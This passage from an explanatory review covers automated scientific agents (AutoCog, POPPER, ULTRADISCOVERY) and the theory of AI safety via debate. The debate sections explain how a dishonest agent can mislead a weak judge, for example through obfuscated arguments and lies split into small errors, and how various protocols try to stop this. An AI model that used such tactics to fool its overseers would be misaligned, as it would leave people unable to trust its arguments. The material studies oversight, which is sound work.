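Besides removing errors from the theories it was given, AutoCog led to a prediction that none of the standard rules makes, and new participants mostly behaved as predicted. The underlying idea isn't entirely new, since diminishing sensitivity is also central to prospect theory, a well-known account of how people make risky choices. The study also wasn't designed to separate diminishing returns from the threshold theory that had tied with it. Someone who only checks whether each rating is at least 1 would also choose A in the example above.

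### Measuring how well an experiment separates theories

AutoCog accepts the first proposal that separates its two theories well enough. A system can also rank experiments by their *expected information gain*, which is the average amount by which the result will reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. For an experiment that ends in "yes" with probability q, the uncertainty about the result, in bits, is

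H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

This is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 when the result is certain. Suppose theory m has probability pₘ of being right and predicts "yes" with probability qₘ. Then

expected information gain = H(Σ pₘqₘ) − Σ pₘH(qₘ)

The first term is the total uncertainty about the result. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain if we knew which theory was right, so it measures the randomness within the theories. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) traces the idea to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who proposed it in 1956.

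Suppose two theories are equally likely, and they predict "yes" with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The average prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each theory's own prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the expected information gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. After a "yes", the probability of the first theory rises from 50% to 90%.

If the two predictions are 0.6 and 0.5 instead, the expected gain is 0.9928 − 0.9855 = 0.0073 bits, and a "yes" raises the probability of the first theory to only 55%. The expected gain from the experiment with the sharper disagreement is about 73 times as large.

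This measure avoids the noisy TV problem, because a coin toss that both theories put at 0.5 has an expected gain of zero. Two learners who put "yes" at 0.9 and 0.6 would have no reason to bet against each other at even odds, but the experiment still has an expected gain of 0.09 bits. Like the bets, however, the measure gives no reason to test for an error that every theory shares.

Chandramouli and colleagues used this measure to choose among their agents' proposals in the simulated study of how people learn categories. Each agent advocated a theory, looked at where the theories' predictions diverged, and proposed experiments to distinguish its own theory from the others. After each experiment, the agents interpreted the result, criticised one another's theories and could revise their own.

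The system could no longer identify the rule-and-exceptions theory once noise, the share of random responses, exceeded 10%. It always identified the theory that people compare new items with remembered examples, even with noise of up to 40%. It usually identified the theory that people group items into clusters, except at the highest noise level.

If the researchers are right to suspect the component that wrote the models, a true theory can lose because its model is badly written, no matter how well its advocate chooses experiments. AutoCog tolerated even more noise, but it was tested with different theories on a different task, so we can't tell which system is more robust.

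### Choosing experiments without advocates

Murphy's Model Discovery Agent doesn't use advocates. A language model proposes candidate models, and ordinary numerical methods do everything else, including choosing the experiments. Because expected information gain is slow to calculate exactly, the agent uses a simpler measure of how much the models disagree:

disagreement = Σ pₘ(μₘ − μ̄)²

Here μₘ is the result that model m predicts, and μ̄ is the average prediction, weighted by each model's probability. For example, if two equally likely models predict 2 and 6, the average is 4 and the disagreement is also 4. In some tasks the agent also divides the disagreement by the amount of noise in the measurements. When the best model fits the data badly, the language model proposes new candidates, so the agent can make progress even if all its current models are wrong.

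In one set of tests, the agent had to find a formula for the speed of a simulated chemical reaction, which could depend on seven quantities such as temperature and acidity. Murphy compared chosen experiments with random ones on 12 reactions. After 15 measurements, the prediction error from experiments chosen by disagreement was 31% of the error from random experiments. With a different method of fitting and weighing the models, it was 13% of the error from random experiments.

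Letting the language model add new candidates to nine standard formulas also helped, raising the share of runs that met the benchmark's accuracy standard by 33 percentage points across all 57 reactions. After 25 measurements, 78% of runs met the standard, compared with 16% for an earlier system that also used a language model.

These tests measured how well the agent predicted new experiments, and two models can make the same predictions for different reasons. Still, the tests show that a system can choose useful experiments without giving any agent a side to defend.

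The same approach can work with human participants. The system in *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* chooses questions by expected information gain. It has a critic that looks for failures in the best current model, but no advocates. In one project on how people work out which object a speaker means, three separate searches each produced a new model. The researchers tested all three on 1,108 new participants, and two predicted people's choices significantly better than the best model the searches had started from.

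The paper also cites simulations in which random experiments led to better estimates of the truth than experiments chosen to separate theories. One plausible reason is that a system focused on where its theories disagree keeps returning to the same questions, while a random experiment may reveal an error the theories share.

### What advocacy adds

Giving each theory an advocate may make it more likely that both face a severe test. Suppose theory A says that an outcome happens one time in 1,000, while theory B says it happens one time in five. If the outcome occurs, the odds shift towards B by a factor of 200. If it doesn't, they shift towards A by a factor of only 1.25. B's advocate would therefore want to run this experiment, while A's advocate would prefer one that puts B at similar risk.

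But an experiment can favour one theory over another only if it separates them, so a neutral designer looks for much the same thing. Jagadish and colleagues compared the two approaches directly. In a control condition, they told the designing agent that it had no stake in either theory and should find the experiment that would best distinguish them. They ran each approach three times on each of three hidden strategies: take-the-best, take-the-worst and repeating the previous choice.

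The researchers measured how much better each agent's first proposed experiment separated the theories than a random experiment did. Neutral and adversarial designs both did well. Their average scores were, respectively, 0.120 and 0.067 with take-the-best, 0.091 and 0.095 with take-the-worst, and 0.097 and 0.076 with repetition. Neutral designs averaged higher in two of the three cases, but the scores varied too much between runs to show a difference between the two approaches.

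The researchers also tried random experiments and tried replacing the agents' metrics with a fixed formula for the difference between two sets of choices. The table gives the number of runs in which AutoCog recovered the hidden strategy.

| Experiments | Metric | Take-the-best | Take-the-worst | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by advocates | Written by agents | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
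| Proposed by a neutral agent | Written by agents | Same as advocates | Same as advocates | 0 of 3 |
| Random | Written by agents | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Proposed by advocates | Fixed formula | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Random | Fixed formula | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Advocates beat the neutral agent only on repetition. This is weak evidence because there were only six runs. If three of them were going to succeed regardless of the instructions, all three would be in the advocates' group one time in 20 by chance. Testing three strategies also made such a chance result more likely.

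The case for designing experiments rather than choosing them at random is stronger, since random experiments never recovered take-the-worst or repetition. But some of that advantage may come from the simulation check, which required an experiment to separate the theories, because the researchers dropped that requirement for random experiments.

Letting agents write their own metrics also seems to matter, because a formula fixed in advance can miss a pattern that its designer didn't expect. For example, if every participant keeps repeating a random first choice, the group will on average choose each product half the time, just as if everyone were guessing, but each person will choose only A or only B. Jagadish and colleagues report that this variation between people helped to reveal the strategy.

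These results support letting agents design both the experiments and the measurements, but they provide little evidence that the agents need to take sides. The test of advocacy was mild, because it changed only the instructions and used the same language model throughout. Neither AutoCog nor the system of Chandramouli and colleagues trains an agent to win. Training might make advocates more inventive, but it would also encourage them to look for metrics that favour their theory for trivial reasons, which AutoCog's prompt already prohibits.

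## Refuting a theory and finding a better one

When an experiment counted against one of AutoCog's theories, another agent could write a replacement. Without a replacement, a refutation may only remove a mistake from an agent's world model. POPPER, a 2025 system, shows how reliably agents can judge a claim they are given. In ULTRADISCOVERY, a simulated world from October 2026, agents start with a false theory and are not given another, which shows how far they get on their own.

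### Testing a claim by attacking its opposite

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system named after the philosopher Karl Popper. It takes a claim in ordinary language, such as "the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2". Interleukin-2 is a protein that immune cells use as a signal. No single measurement settles a claim like this, so the system tests several of its consequences.

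POPPER tries to refute the *null hypothesis*, which is the opposite of the claim. Here the null is that ZAP70 doesn't regulate interleukin-2. If that is true, ZAP70's activity shouldn't rise and fall with that of genes known to work with interleukin-2. Evidence that it does counts against the null and therefore in favour of the claim. This is the usual logic of statistics, but it differs from Popper's account, in which tests try to refute the theory itself. A claim that fails every test in POPPER has gained no support but hasn't been shown to be false, although the model's instructions are to call it false in the final report.

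One language-model agent designs each test, then criticises and revises its design. It sees the column names of the available datasets but not the data, so it can't choose a test whose result it already knows. A *relevance checker*, another prompted model, scores how strongly the test bears on the claim, and the system discards tests with low scores. Another agent then writes and runs the analysis. The system doesn't reward any of these agents for refuting a claim.

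### Combining the results

Each test produces a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. An agent that runs one test and rejects the null whenever p is below 0.1 will reject a true null 10% of the time. If it runs up to five independent tests and stops at the first p below 0.1, it will reject a true null 41% of the time, because 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41.

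POPPER avoids this by turning each p-value into an *e-value*, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the null is true. An e-value is like the payout from staking 1 on a bet against the null. If the null is true, the bettor can't expect a profit. The conversion is

e = κ × p^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1

The paper's worked example matches κ = ½, which gives e = 1/(2√p). When the null is true, an exact p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average value of e is 1.

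The system multiplies the e-values together, like a gambler who stakes all the winnings on the next bet. When the null is true, none of the bets is favourable, and no rule for when to stop can make the sequence favourable, so the product also averages at most 1. The chance that it reaches 10 is therefore at most one in ten, because otherwise those cases alone would push the average above 1. By the same reasoning, the chance of reaching 1/α is at most α. Huang and colleagues chose α = 0.1, so POPPER accepts a claim once the product reaches 10.

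Three tests of the ZAP70 claim produced these values:

| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does ZAP70's protein bind to others in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does ZAP70's activity correlate with that of genes in the pathway? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| Do rare variants of ZAP70 go with related immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 61.5 |

Another test, between the second and third, failed to run. The paper reports a final product of 30.78. This is about half of 61.5, as we would expect if the software counted the failed test as a p-value of 1. Both products are well above 10, so POPPER accepted the claim.

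Because testing can stop at any time, a single test has to reach p = 0.0025, rather than 0.1, to settle the matter alone. The guarantee holds only if the null of each test follows from the main null, the p-values are valid, and the choice of test doesn't depend on the data it will use. The first two conditions rely on the language model's judgement.

### How well POPPER judges claims

To create false claims, Huang and colleagues shuffled the columns of real datasets, which destroys any relationship between them. POPPER accepted 8 to 10% of these false claims across three collections, close to the intended limit. Its *power*, the share of true claims it accepted, was 58 to 64%. Without the relevance checker, POPPER accepted 34% of the false claims about interleukin-2 instead of 8%. So criticism reduced errors here, but the checker criticized the tests rather than the claim.

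Nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians, all with a PhD or working towards one, also judged claims about interleukin-2. Their error rate and power did not differ significantly from POPPER's, and POPPER was 9.7 times as fast. The comparison covered only nine true and nine false claims, so it could have missed a sizeable difference.

These results are from 2025 and come mostly from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted 78% of the false interleukin-2 claims, which shows that the mathematics helps little when the model chooses or runs the tests badly.

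*Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) later tested the weak point directly by giving agents 425 questions with datasets from real research and comparing their p-values with those of expert-checked analyses. On the harder questions, GPT-5.4 reached the right conclusion in 58.3% of attempts, but it reached the right conclusion and also reported a p-value close to the reference in only 30.5%. In one case it noticed a few extreme values but still used a method that such values distort, and it reported a relationship that a more suitable test did not find. A p-value that differs from the reference isn't always invalid, because several methods may be defensible, but p-values that are too small would break POPPER's guarantee. Training can help a little, as a much smaller model rewarded mainly for accurate p-values scored 65.8% and 33.0% on the same questions.

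Even if POPPER's error rate holds, most of the claims it accepts could be false. Suppose agents propose 1,000 claims, of which 50 are true. With 60% power and a 10% error rate, POPPER would accept 30 true claims and 95 false ones. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest ways to control the share of false discoveries instead. The quality of the accepted claims therefore depends heavily on whoever proposes them.

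### A world where the first theory is wrong

*ULTRADISCOVERY* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a world with five areas: a fen with feeding equipment, a set of production units, a set of signalling units, a shipping floor and a registry. An agent has 200 actions, which it can use to move around, read instruments, wait or maintain objects. The world resets every 24 time steps, and only the agent's notes survive.

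In a tutorial, the agent learns the theory that every visible object is a separate individual that works at its own rate. This is exactly right for the tutorial's objects, but in the main world each area has some objects that don't behave as predicted. Every cycle there also ends with most of the world stalling. The agent has to explain the stall and then predict three instrument readings after an intervention it has never observed.

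In fact, several objects can be the same hidden individual. An individual acts once per time step, and its objects take turns, so an object that shares an individual with three others is active only every fourth step. Some kinds of maintenance move an object from one individual to another. At the end of each cycle, scheduled maintenance groups all 36 objects into nine individuals, so most objects are inactive at any given step.

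The one law that explains all five anomalies is hard to discover because each area's anomaly also has a plausible local explanation, such as a shared power supply or two signals colliding on one channel. An agent can patch the theory five times without noticing the law.

Li and colleagues divided the route to that law into 18 findings, three in each area and three that connect areas. A finding counts if the agent has gathered the evidence and written the conclusion in its notes. The researchers also recorded whether the agent made three larger changes to the theory in its notes: dropping the claim that each object is a separate individual, proposing the hidden identity, and redescribing the world in terms of that identity.

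Eleven models played the game in a basic harness. When they had to work out the description of the world themselves (the *open* condition), they dropped the false axiom in 46% of episodes on average. They never proposed the hidden identity or redescribed the world. A script given the law in advance needs only 39 actions to collect the necessary readings and make its prediction, so the agents had enough actions but didn't choose the right ones.

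### More tests, but few more findings

The researchers then added one of three procedures to the harness and ran five of the models again in the open condition:

| Procedure | What the agent does | Extra findings, out of 18 (interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-critique | Periodically rewrites its best explanation, the open puzzles and the beliefs that evidence contradicts | 0.23 (−0.08 to 0.55) |
| Falsification | Keeps rival explanations with their predictions, and screens its next test by which of them it could refute | 0.26 (−0.03 to 0.56) |
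| Evolution | Varies a set of candidate explanations and keeps those that best fit past events | 0.18 (−0.10 to 0.50) |

Falsification clearly changed what the agents did. The number of episodes in which they never intervened in the world fell from 18 of 39 without it to 5 of 39 with it. But the gain in findings was small and may be zero. It was no better than the gain from self-critique, which needed about a twentieth as many extra model calls.

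A single agent held the theory, wrote the rival explanations and chose the tests, and no opponent was rewarded for refuting the theory. The experiment therefore shows what telling an agent to falsify its own theory can do, but it did not test what a rewarded opponent would add.

Telling agents in general terms how the hidden law works helped more. In the comparison of all eleven models, it roughly tripled the number of interventions and added one finding on average (0.8 to 1.2). The two experiments used different sets of models, so we can compare the gains only roughly. But the difference makes sense, because an agent must be able to state an explanation before it can design a test that could refute it. If all the rival explanations treat objects as separate individuals, comparing them won't lead the agent to test for shared identity.

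Two stronger systems, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each running in its developer's own software, made 7.6 and 7.1 findings per episode, compared with 3.5 for the eleven models on the same four versions of the world. Fable redescribed the world in 5 of its 8 open episodes, though neither system proposed the hidden identity. In one of these episodes, Fable predicted two of the three readings exactly and missed the third by one. No system predicted all three within 200 actions. Fable did so once with 600 actions, after receiving both the description of the law and records that combined evidence from different areas. These results don't separate the model's effect from that of its software, but they suggest that the gap between rejecting a theory and replacing it narrows as systems improve.

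Other studies find that procedures matter less than the model. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 25,000 runs by three older models, including GPT-4o. In 68% of the runs whose reasoning the researchers classified, agents ignored evidence they had gathered, and in 26% they changed a belief because of a refutation. The models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the choice between two harnesses for only 1.5%.

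In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) tried to automate the search for a new perspective. One agent wrote programs to find recurring patterns in DNA, and had to state a hypothesis and a prediction before each test. When it got stuck, a second agent started without the history of failed attempts, using a prompt that included a challenge to an assumption and an idea from another field, such as architecture. The system produced a program that beat a standard tool. Smith then compared ten versions of the loop with blind sampling, which meant drawing programs from the same model and keeping the best. Seven of the ten did no better than blind sampling, and the full procedure did worse at seven to eight times the cost. This is only one task, and a program can score well without its author understanding why, so the result is better evidence about improving programs than about finding true explanations.

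Asking for a refutable claim doesn't necessarily produce a better claim either. *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) had models propose research ideas and name the result that would prove each one wrong. This made the ideas easier to audit but didn't improve their quality.

### The case for experiments designed to break a claim

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that refutation is becoming more important because agents make supporting evidence so easy to produce. An agent writing software can find some of its mistakes by running each version, but an agent that reanalyses a fixed dataset may only find another explanation that fits. New experiments can rule explanations out, but a data-analysis agent usually can't run them.

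In one illustration of the problem, two agents analysed the same American health survey. One had to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood are less depressed, and the other had to find no relationship. Both succeeded with defensible methods. The first estimated that an extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre goes with a depression score 0.045 points lower (95% interval −0.068 to −0.023). The second reported an increase of 0.0005 points per nanomole (interval −0.005 to 0.006).

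The two results conflict less than they seem to. The second interval, expressed per 10 nanomoles, runs from −0.05 to 0.06, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent's analysis was too imprecise to detect the effect, so it provided no evidence that the effect was absent. A critic that is rewarded whenever an effect fails to appear can earn that reward by choosing a weak test.

A larger experiment confirms how much the instructions matter. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran 4,946 analyses of three datasets. Agents told that the hypothesis was implausible supported it much less often than agents encouraged to hunt for support, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made a modest difference. An AI auditor rejected a third of the analyses, but the results of the rest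 still conflicted.

Fa and Culjak propose that an agent's claim should count as complete only when it comes with the best attempt to refute it. Authors would submit analyses that others can run, and reviewers would use agents to try to break the main conclusion. Serious attempts at refutation used to take too much time to require for every claim, but an agent that can produce an analysis at almost no cost can attack one just as cheaply. Fa and Culjak would treat the result as a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it.

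They see POPPER as a step in this direction, but object that it has used only existing data. In one of its false positives, for example, the designing agent proposed a reasonable test of whether a gene regulates interleukin-2, but the agent that ran it looked only at what affects the gene's activity in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. The result was highly significant but irrelevant to the claim. A better analysis could have caught this mistake. An experiment that changes the gene's activity and measures interleukin-2 would test the claim directly, but such experiments are slow and, in some fields, impossible.

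Agents may also need explicit instructions to consider that an expected effect is absent. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked 26 models to propose hypotheses for puzzles from recent scientific papers, and surveyed the papers' authors about the results. The papers' authors had predicted no effect in 0.8% of papers, and every model did so far less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had predicted no effect, none of the models did. The authors may have had preliminary results that the models lacked, and each model had only one attempt, with no critic. POPPER's agents state a null hypothesis for every test because their prompt requires it, but they try to reject it, whereas the scientists who predicted no effect expected the null to be true.

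### What to reward a critic for

A separate critic might reject a false theory more readily than the lone agents in ULTRADISCOVERY, but those agents often dropped the axiom without a critic. A critic that earns a point for each refutation has no reason to help find a replacement once the axiom is refuted. The theory's author can then respond with a separate patch for each area, and a critic that tests each patch only where it applies may find nothing wrong. A more useful challenge would be to do maintenance on a signalling unit and check whether a shipment changes, because none of the patches predicts a change.

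A reward could encourage such challenges if the critic earned it only when its own theory predicted the result better than the author's, as in Schmidhuber's betting game. The critic would then have to propose a theory. Judging both theories on new interventions would also make it harder to win with a weak test, because the critic would earn no reward when both theories predicted the result equally well.

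This still requires a critic that can think of a different theory. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends giving agents different data, assumptions and search methods so that they don't all make the same errors. Using models from different companies may not be enough. The eleven models in ULTRADISCOVERY came from six families, and none proposed the hidden identity in the open condition.

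## Debate before a judge and what has been proved about it

Many disputes can't be settled by an experiment and depend on a long chain of reasoning, such as whether a contract has a loophole or whether a large program is safe to install. The person deciding may know much less than the agents. In a *debate*, the agents argue before this person, or before a model trained to predict the person's verdicts, and the verdict determines their reward. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train models on questions that people can't answer directly. Theorists have since proved much about which questions such a judge can settle, and later proofs make more realistic assumptions about the agents.

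### The game and its rewards

A debate between two agents goes as follows:

1. Both agents see a question, and each states an answer. The answers may be the same.
2. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the debate and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
4. The reward is zero-sum, for example +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.

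Each agent writes its own answer and criticizes the other's. After training, a user can take an agent's first answer without running the debate.

Suppose two agents debate where a traveller should go on vacation. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first agent points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge only has to assess each point as it comes up, without having thought of passports beforehand. The first agent can't now switch to Hawaii, because that would concede that Alaska wasn't the best answer.

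Lying is harder when agents must commit to their answers in advance. In a small test with handwritten digits, two agents revealed six pixels of an image to a weak judge. The honest agent won 74.4% of games when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, and 88.9% when the liar had to commit to one false answer before the game.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, an agent does best by telling the truth. For example, two people might debate whether a photograph that the judge can't see shows a cat or a dog. The honest debater says that a small rectangle in the photograph contains the cat's green eye. The liar says it is a blade of grass, and the honest debater replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each new lie has to fit more facts. But the claim holds only if the other agent can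 find the flaw in a lie and the judge can recognise the flaw once someone points it out. Irving and colleagues treat this as something to test.

*AI Safety via Debate* (2018) kept the reward zero-sum to prevent collusion, since there was no independent way to recognise honesty and reward it directly. But a losing agent may gamble on a misleading statement. A graded score between −1 and 1 would make that less attractive. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) points out that the 2018 paper doesn't formally analyse this game. The 2018 theorem concerns a simpler version, in which a computer program replaces the judge.

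### Finding one error in a thousand steps

Suppose an author presents a calculation with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and the judge has time to check only one step. The author states the result after step 500. If that result is wrong, the error is in the first half; otherwise, it is in the second. The critic says which half contains the error, and the author then states the result in the middle of that half. Each round roughly halves the disputed part, so after ten rounds only one step is left. The agents agree on the number that goes into that step but disagree about the number that comes out. The judge carries out the step and sees who is right.

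The author can't hide an error by inventing false midpoints, because a chain that starts from a true number and ends at a false one must contain a false step. A lying critic can't win against a correct calculation, since every step it could lead the judge to is correct. Narrowing a million steps down to one would take only 20 rounds. The judge sees only that last step, but the critic chose it and had an incentive to pick a wrong one.

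The method fails for a simulation in which each step involves chance. Whoever writes the simulation could pick random outcomes that are plausible one at a time but almost impossible together, so no single step would be wrong. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

### Why a judge can settle any question in PSPACE

A procedure runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. When n is 100, n² is 10,000, but 2ⁿ, which isn't polynomial, is about 10³⁰. *PSPACE* is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues showed that a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE if both agents play perfectly.

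The table shows how the range of questions the judge can decide grows with the number of statements. The author wants the verdict to be "yes", and the critic wants it to be "no".

| Statements | The answer is "yes" if | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | the judge can work it out alone | P |
| One | the author has a statement that convinces the judge | NP |
| Two | the author has a statement that convinces the judge whatever the critic replies | Σ₂P |
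| A polynomial number | the author always has a good next statement, whatever the critic replies | PSPACE |

In symbols, the last row is

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

Here q is the question, the x's are the statements, H is the judge's procedure, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Mathematicians already knew that every question in PSPACE can take this form, so the proof is only a couple of lines long.

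One question of this kind is how many prime numbers have at most 1,000 binary digits. That range contains 2¹⁰⁰⁰ numbers, far too many to check. In a debate, the author states how many primes are in the whole range and in each half, and the judge checks that the halves add up. The critic says which half is miscounted, and the author splits that half in the same way. After about 1,000 rounds a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

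Irving and colleagues describe the theorem as an analogy, because it assumes the agents have unlimited computing power. To answer a question about the number of primes, for example, an honest agent has to know the number before the debate begins. The theorem therefore shows that a weak judge can recognise a correct answer, but the agents have to supply the knowledge in it. Debate also can't replace missing observations. If nobody reveals how a coin landed, the agents can't usefully debate whether it was heads.

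### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how much of a debate the judge has to read. Its measure, *debate query complexity*, is the smallest number of bits of the question and the debate that a judge must read to reach the right verdict, however the dishonest debater argues.

They use *cross-examination*, a technique that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano brought to debate in 2020. The judge would normally reach a verdict by a procedure made up of m elementary operations, each of which combines two bits into one. In a cross-examination, the author carries out the whole procedure and writes down every result. The critic either accepts this or gives the number of one operation that is wrong. The judge reads that number, which takes log₂ m bits, and then the operation's two inputs and its result:

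bits read = log₂ m + 3

For a procedure with a million operations, this comes to about 23 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any question in PSPACE, the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. A judge can't do much better, because each bit has two possible values, so reading ℓ bits can lead the judge to at most 2^ℓ − 1 different places. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge has to read at least log₂ n bits.

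The paper gives a figure of around 20 readings for a million-bit question, but this is close to the minimum. If the judge's procedure needed n² operations, the formula would give 43. A person could manage either number. These results assume agents with unlimited computing power, so they don't show that real agents could supply the right 20 bits.

### When neither agent can find the flaw

In the 1,000-step example, the critic knew the correct result at every midpoint. A real critic may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it came up in experiments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with her example of prime numbers.

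Someone multiplies two secret 300-digit primes to make a 600-digit number. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. A lying author claims that the number is prime. If it weren't, it would have a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the author divides the range up to the square root into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a prime factor.

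Both agents know that exactly one of these ten claims is false, but neither knows which. If the critic guesses, it has a one-in-ten chance of choosing the right interval. The author then divides the chosen interval into ten smaller ones. Reaching a single number takes about 300 rounds, so the critic's chance of guessing right every time is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰. After one wrong guess, all the author's remaining claims are true and the author wins.

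In this case, the critic could win if the rules let it show the judge the Miller–Rabin test. Many questions have no such shortcut. The judge can't accept the objection that there must be an error somewhere, because a lying critic could raise the same objection to an honest author's similar argument about a number that really is prime. Making a false argument of this kind is easier than refuting it.

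### Making the author write everything out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by requiring the complete argument, with every step in a form a person could check. The lying author in the example would have to show that each possible factor fails to divide the number. That list would have around 10³⁰⁰ entries, so the author can't present the argument. If an argument is short enough to write out, the critic can check every step and point to a wrong one.

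The method is called *doubly efficient* because it limits the work of both the honest agent and the judge. Suppose a procedure that consults human judgement takes T steps and needs S units of memory. The honest agent's work grows in proportion to T log T, and the judge's in proportion to S log T. When T is a million, T log₂ T is about 20 million. The judge needs to consult a person only a constant number of times, however long the argument is. These bounds hold even if the dishonest agent has unlimited computing power.

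Competition between the agents is essential to this result. Earlier theorems had shown that a weak computer can check the claims of one powerful program, but they require the rules for checking to be mathematically precise. They fail when some steps depend on human judgement, which an algorithm can consult but can't break down into precise rules. Two competing agents make efficient checking possible again. If a model drafts a long contract, for example, people would have to judge only a small, fixed number of sentences, because the competing agent picks out what is worth disputing.

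The drawback is that somebody has to produce the full argument. The 2025 paper compares this to requiring a programmer to document how and why every piece of a large program works, so that the documentation already contains an answer to every plausible objection. In the halving method, the agents only have to spell out the part they disagree about.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

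Prover-estimator debate, which the 2025 paper introduces, keeps the advantage of spelling out only the disputed part. The critic no longer has to locate an error. It says how likely each of the author's claims is to be true, and the author looks for mistakes in these probabilities. (The paper calls the author the *prover* and the critic the *estimator*.)

1. The author answers a yes-or-no question, and the critic gives the probability that the correct answer is "yes". The author receives a small reward if a random draw from this probability matches its answer.
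2. The author says whether the critic's probability is too low, too high or about right. It then breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The critic gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The system draws an answer to each subclaim at random from these probabilities and works out whether the main claim would then be true.
5. The author gains, and the critic loses, an amount given by the formula below.
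6. The author chooses a subclaim, and the agents repeat steps 2 to 5 for it. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

author's reward = weight × direction × (result − critic's probability)

The direction is +1 if the author said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". The result is 1 if the claim turns out to be true and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the critic gives a claim a probability of 0.4, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply 0.7. An author that said "too low" then gains 0.3 times the weight on average. The critic therefore has to be consistent from one round to the next, and in the last round its probability has to match human judgement.

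Suppose the author breaks a false claim into ten subclaims, and neither agent can tell which one is false. The critic says exactly one is false and gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the author chooses is probably true, so the critic's probability is off by only 0.1. If the author does the same again, the next error is about 0.01. The author can't earn much from errors this small, even though the critic never found the flaw.

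An honest author needs protection too, because a critic could assign low probabilities to true claims. The protocol protects the author by requiring *stability*. An argument has stability ρ if, for every ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. A smaller ρ means a more robust argument.

Suppose someone claims that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. The claim fails if a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, because only half of all the studies then support the drug. If we choose that quarter at random, each favourable study is wrong with probability ¼ and the claim always fails, so ρ is 4. In an argument with 100 subclaims that must all be true, one false subclaim is enough to make the argument fail. If we choose it at random, each subclaim is wrong with probability 1/100, so ρ is 100.

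Stability prevents the critic from dividing a lie into very small errors across many subclaims. Suppose ρ is 4 and the critic gives a true claim a probability of only 0.6, an error of 0.4. To stay consistent, it has to be wrong by at least 0.1 about some subclaim. The weight in the formula grows by a factor of ρ each round, so the author can earn as much from that smaller error as from the original one.

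With d levels of subclaims, an honest author that has a stable argument and can answer its own subclaims gets an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly every question. For any author strategy, some critic with moderately more computing power can limit the author's average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions the author answers correctly. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, the guaranteed reward is 1/256, or about 0.004, while the last round alone can change the score by up to 1. Random variation in training could easily hide such a small incentive.

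The result has other limitations. The bound on the critic's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. The factor is about a billion when q is 10. The proof also fixes the author's strategy first and then shows that a critic can answer it (a *Stackelberg equilibrium*), so the critic may have to learn a new strategy if the author changes. A correct but unstable argument loses on average, because the protocol can't distinguish it from an obfuscated one. The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, and its main theorem contained an error that the July 2026 version corrects.

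### Objecting that an argument is too fragile

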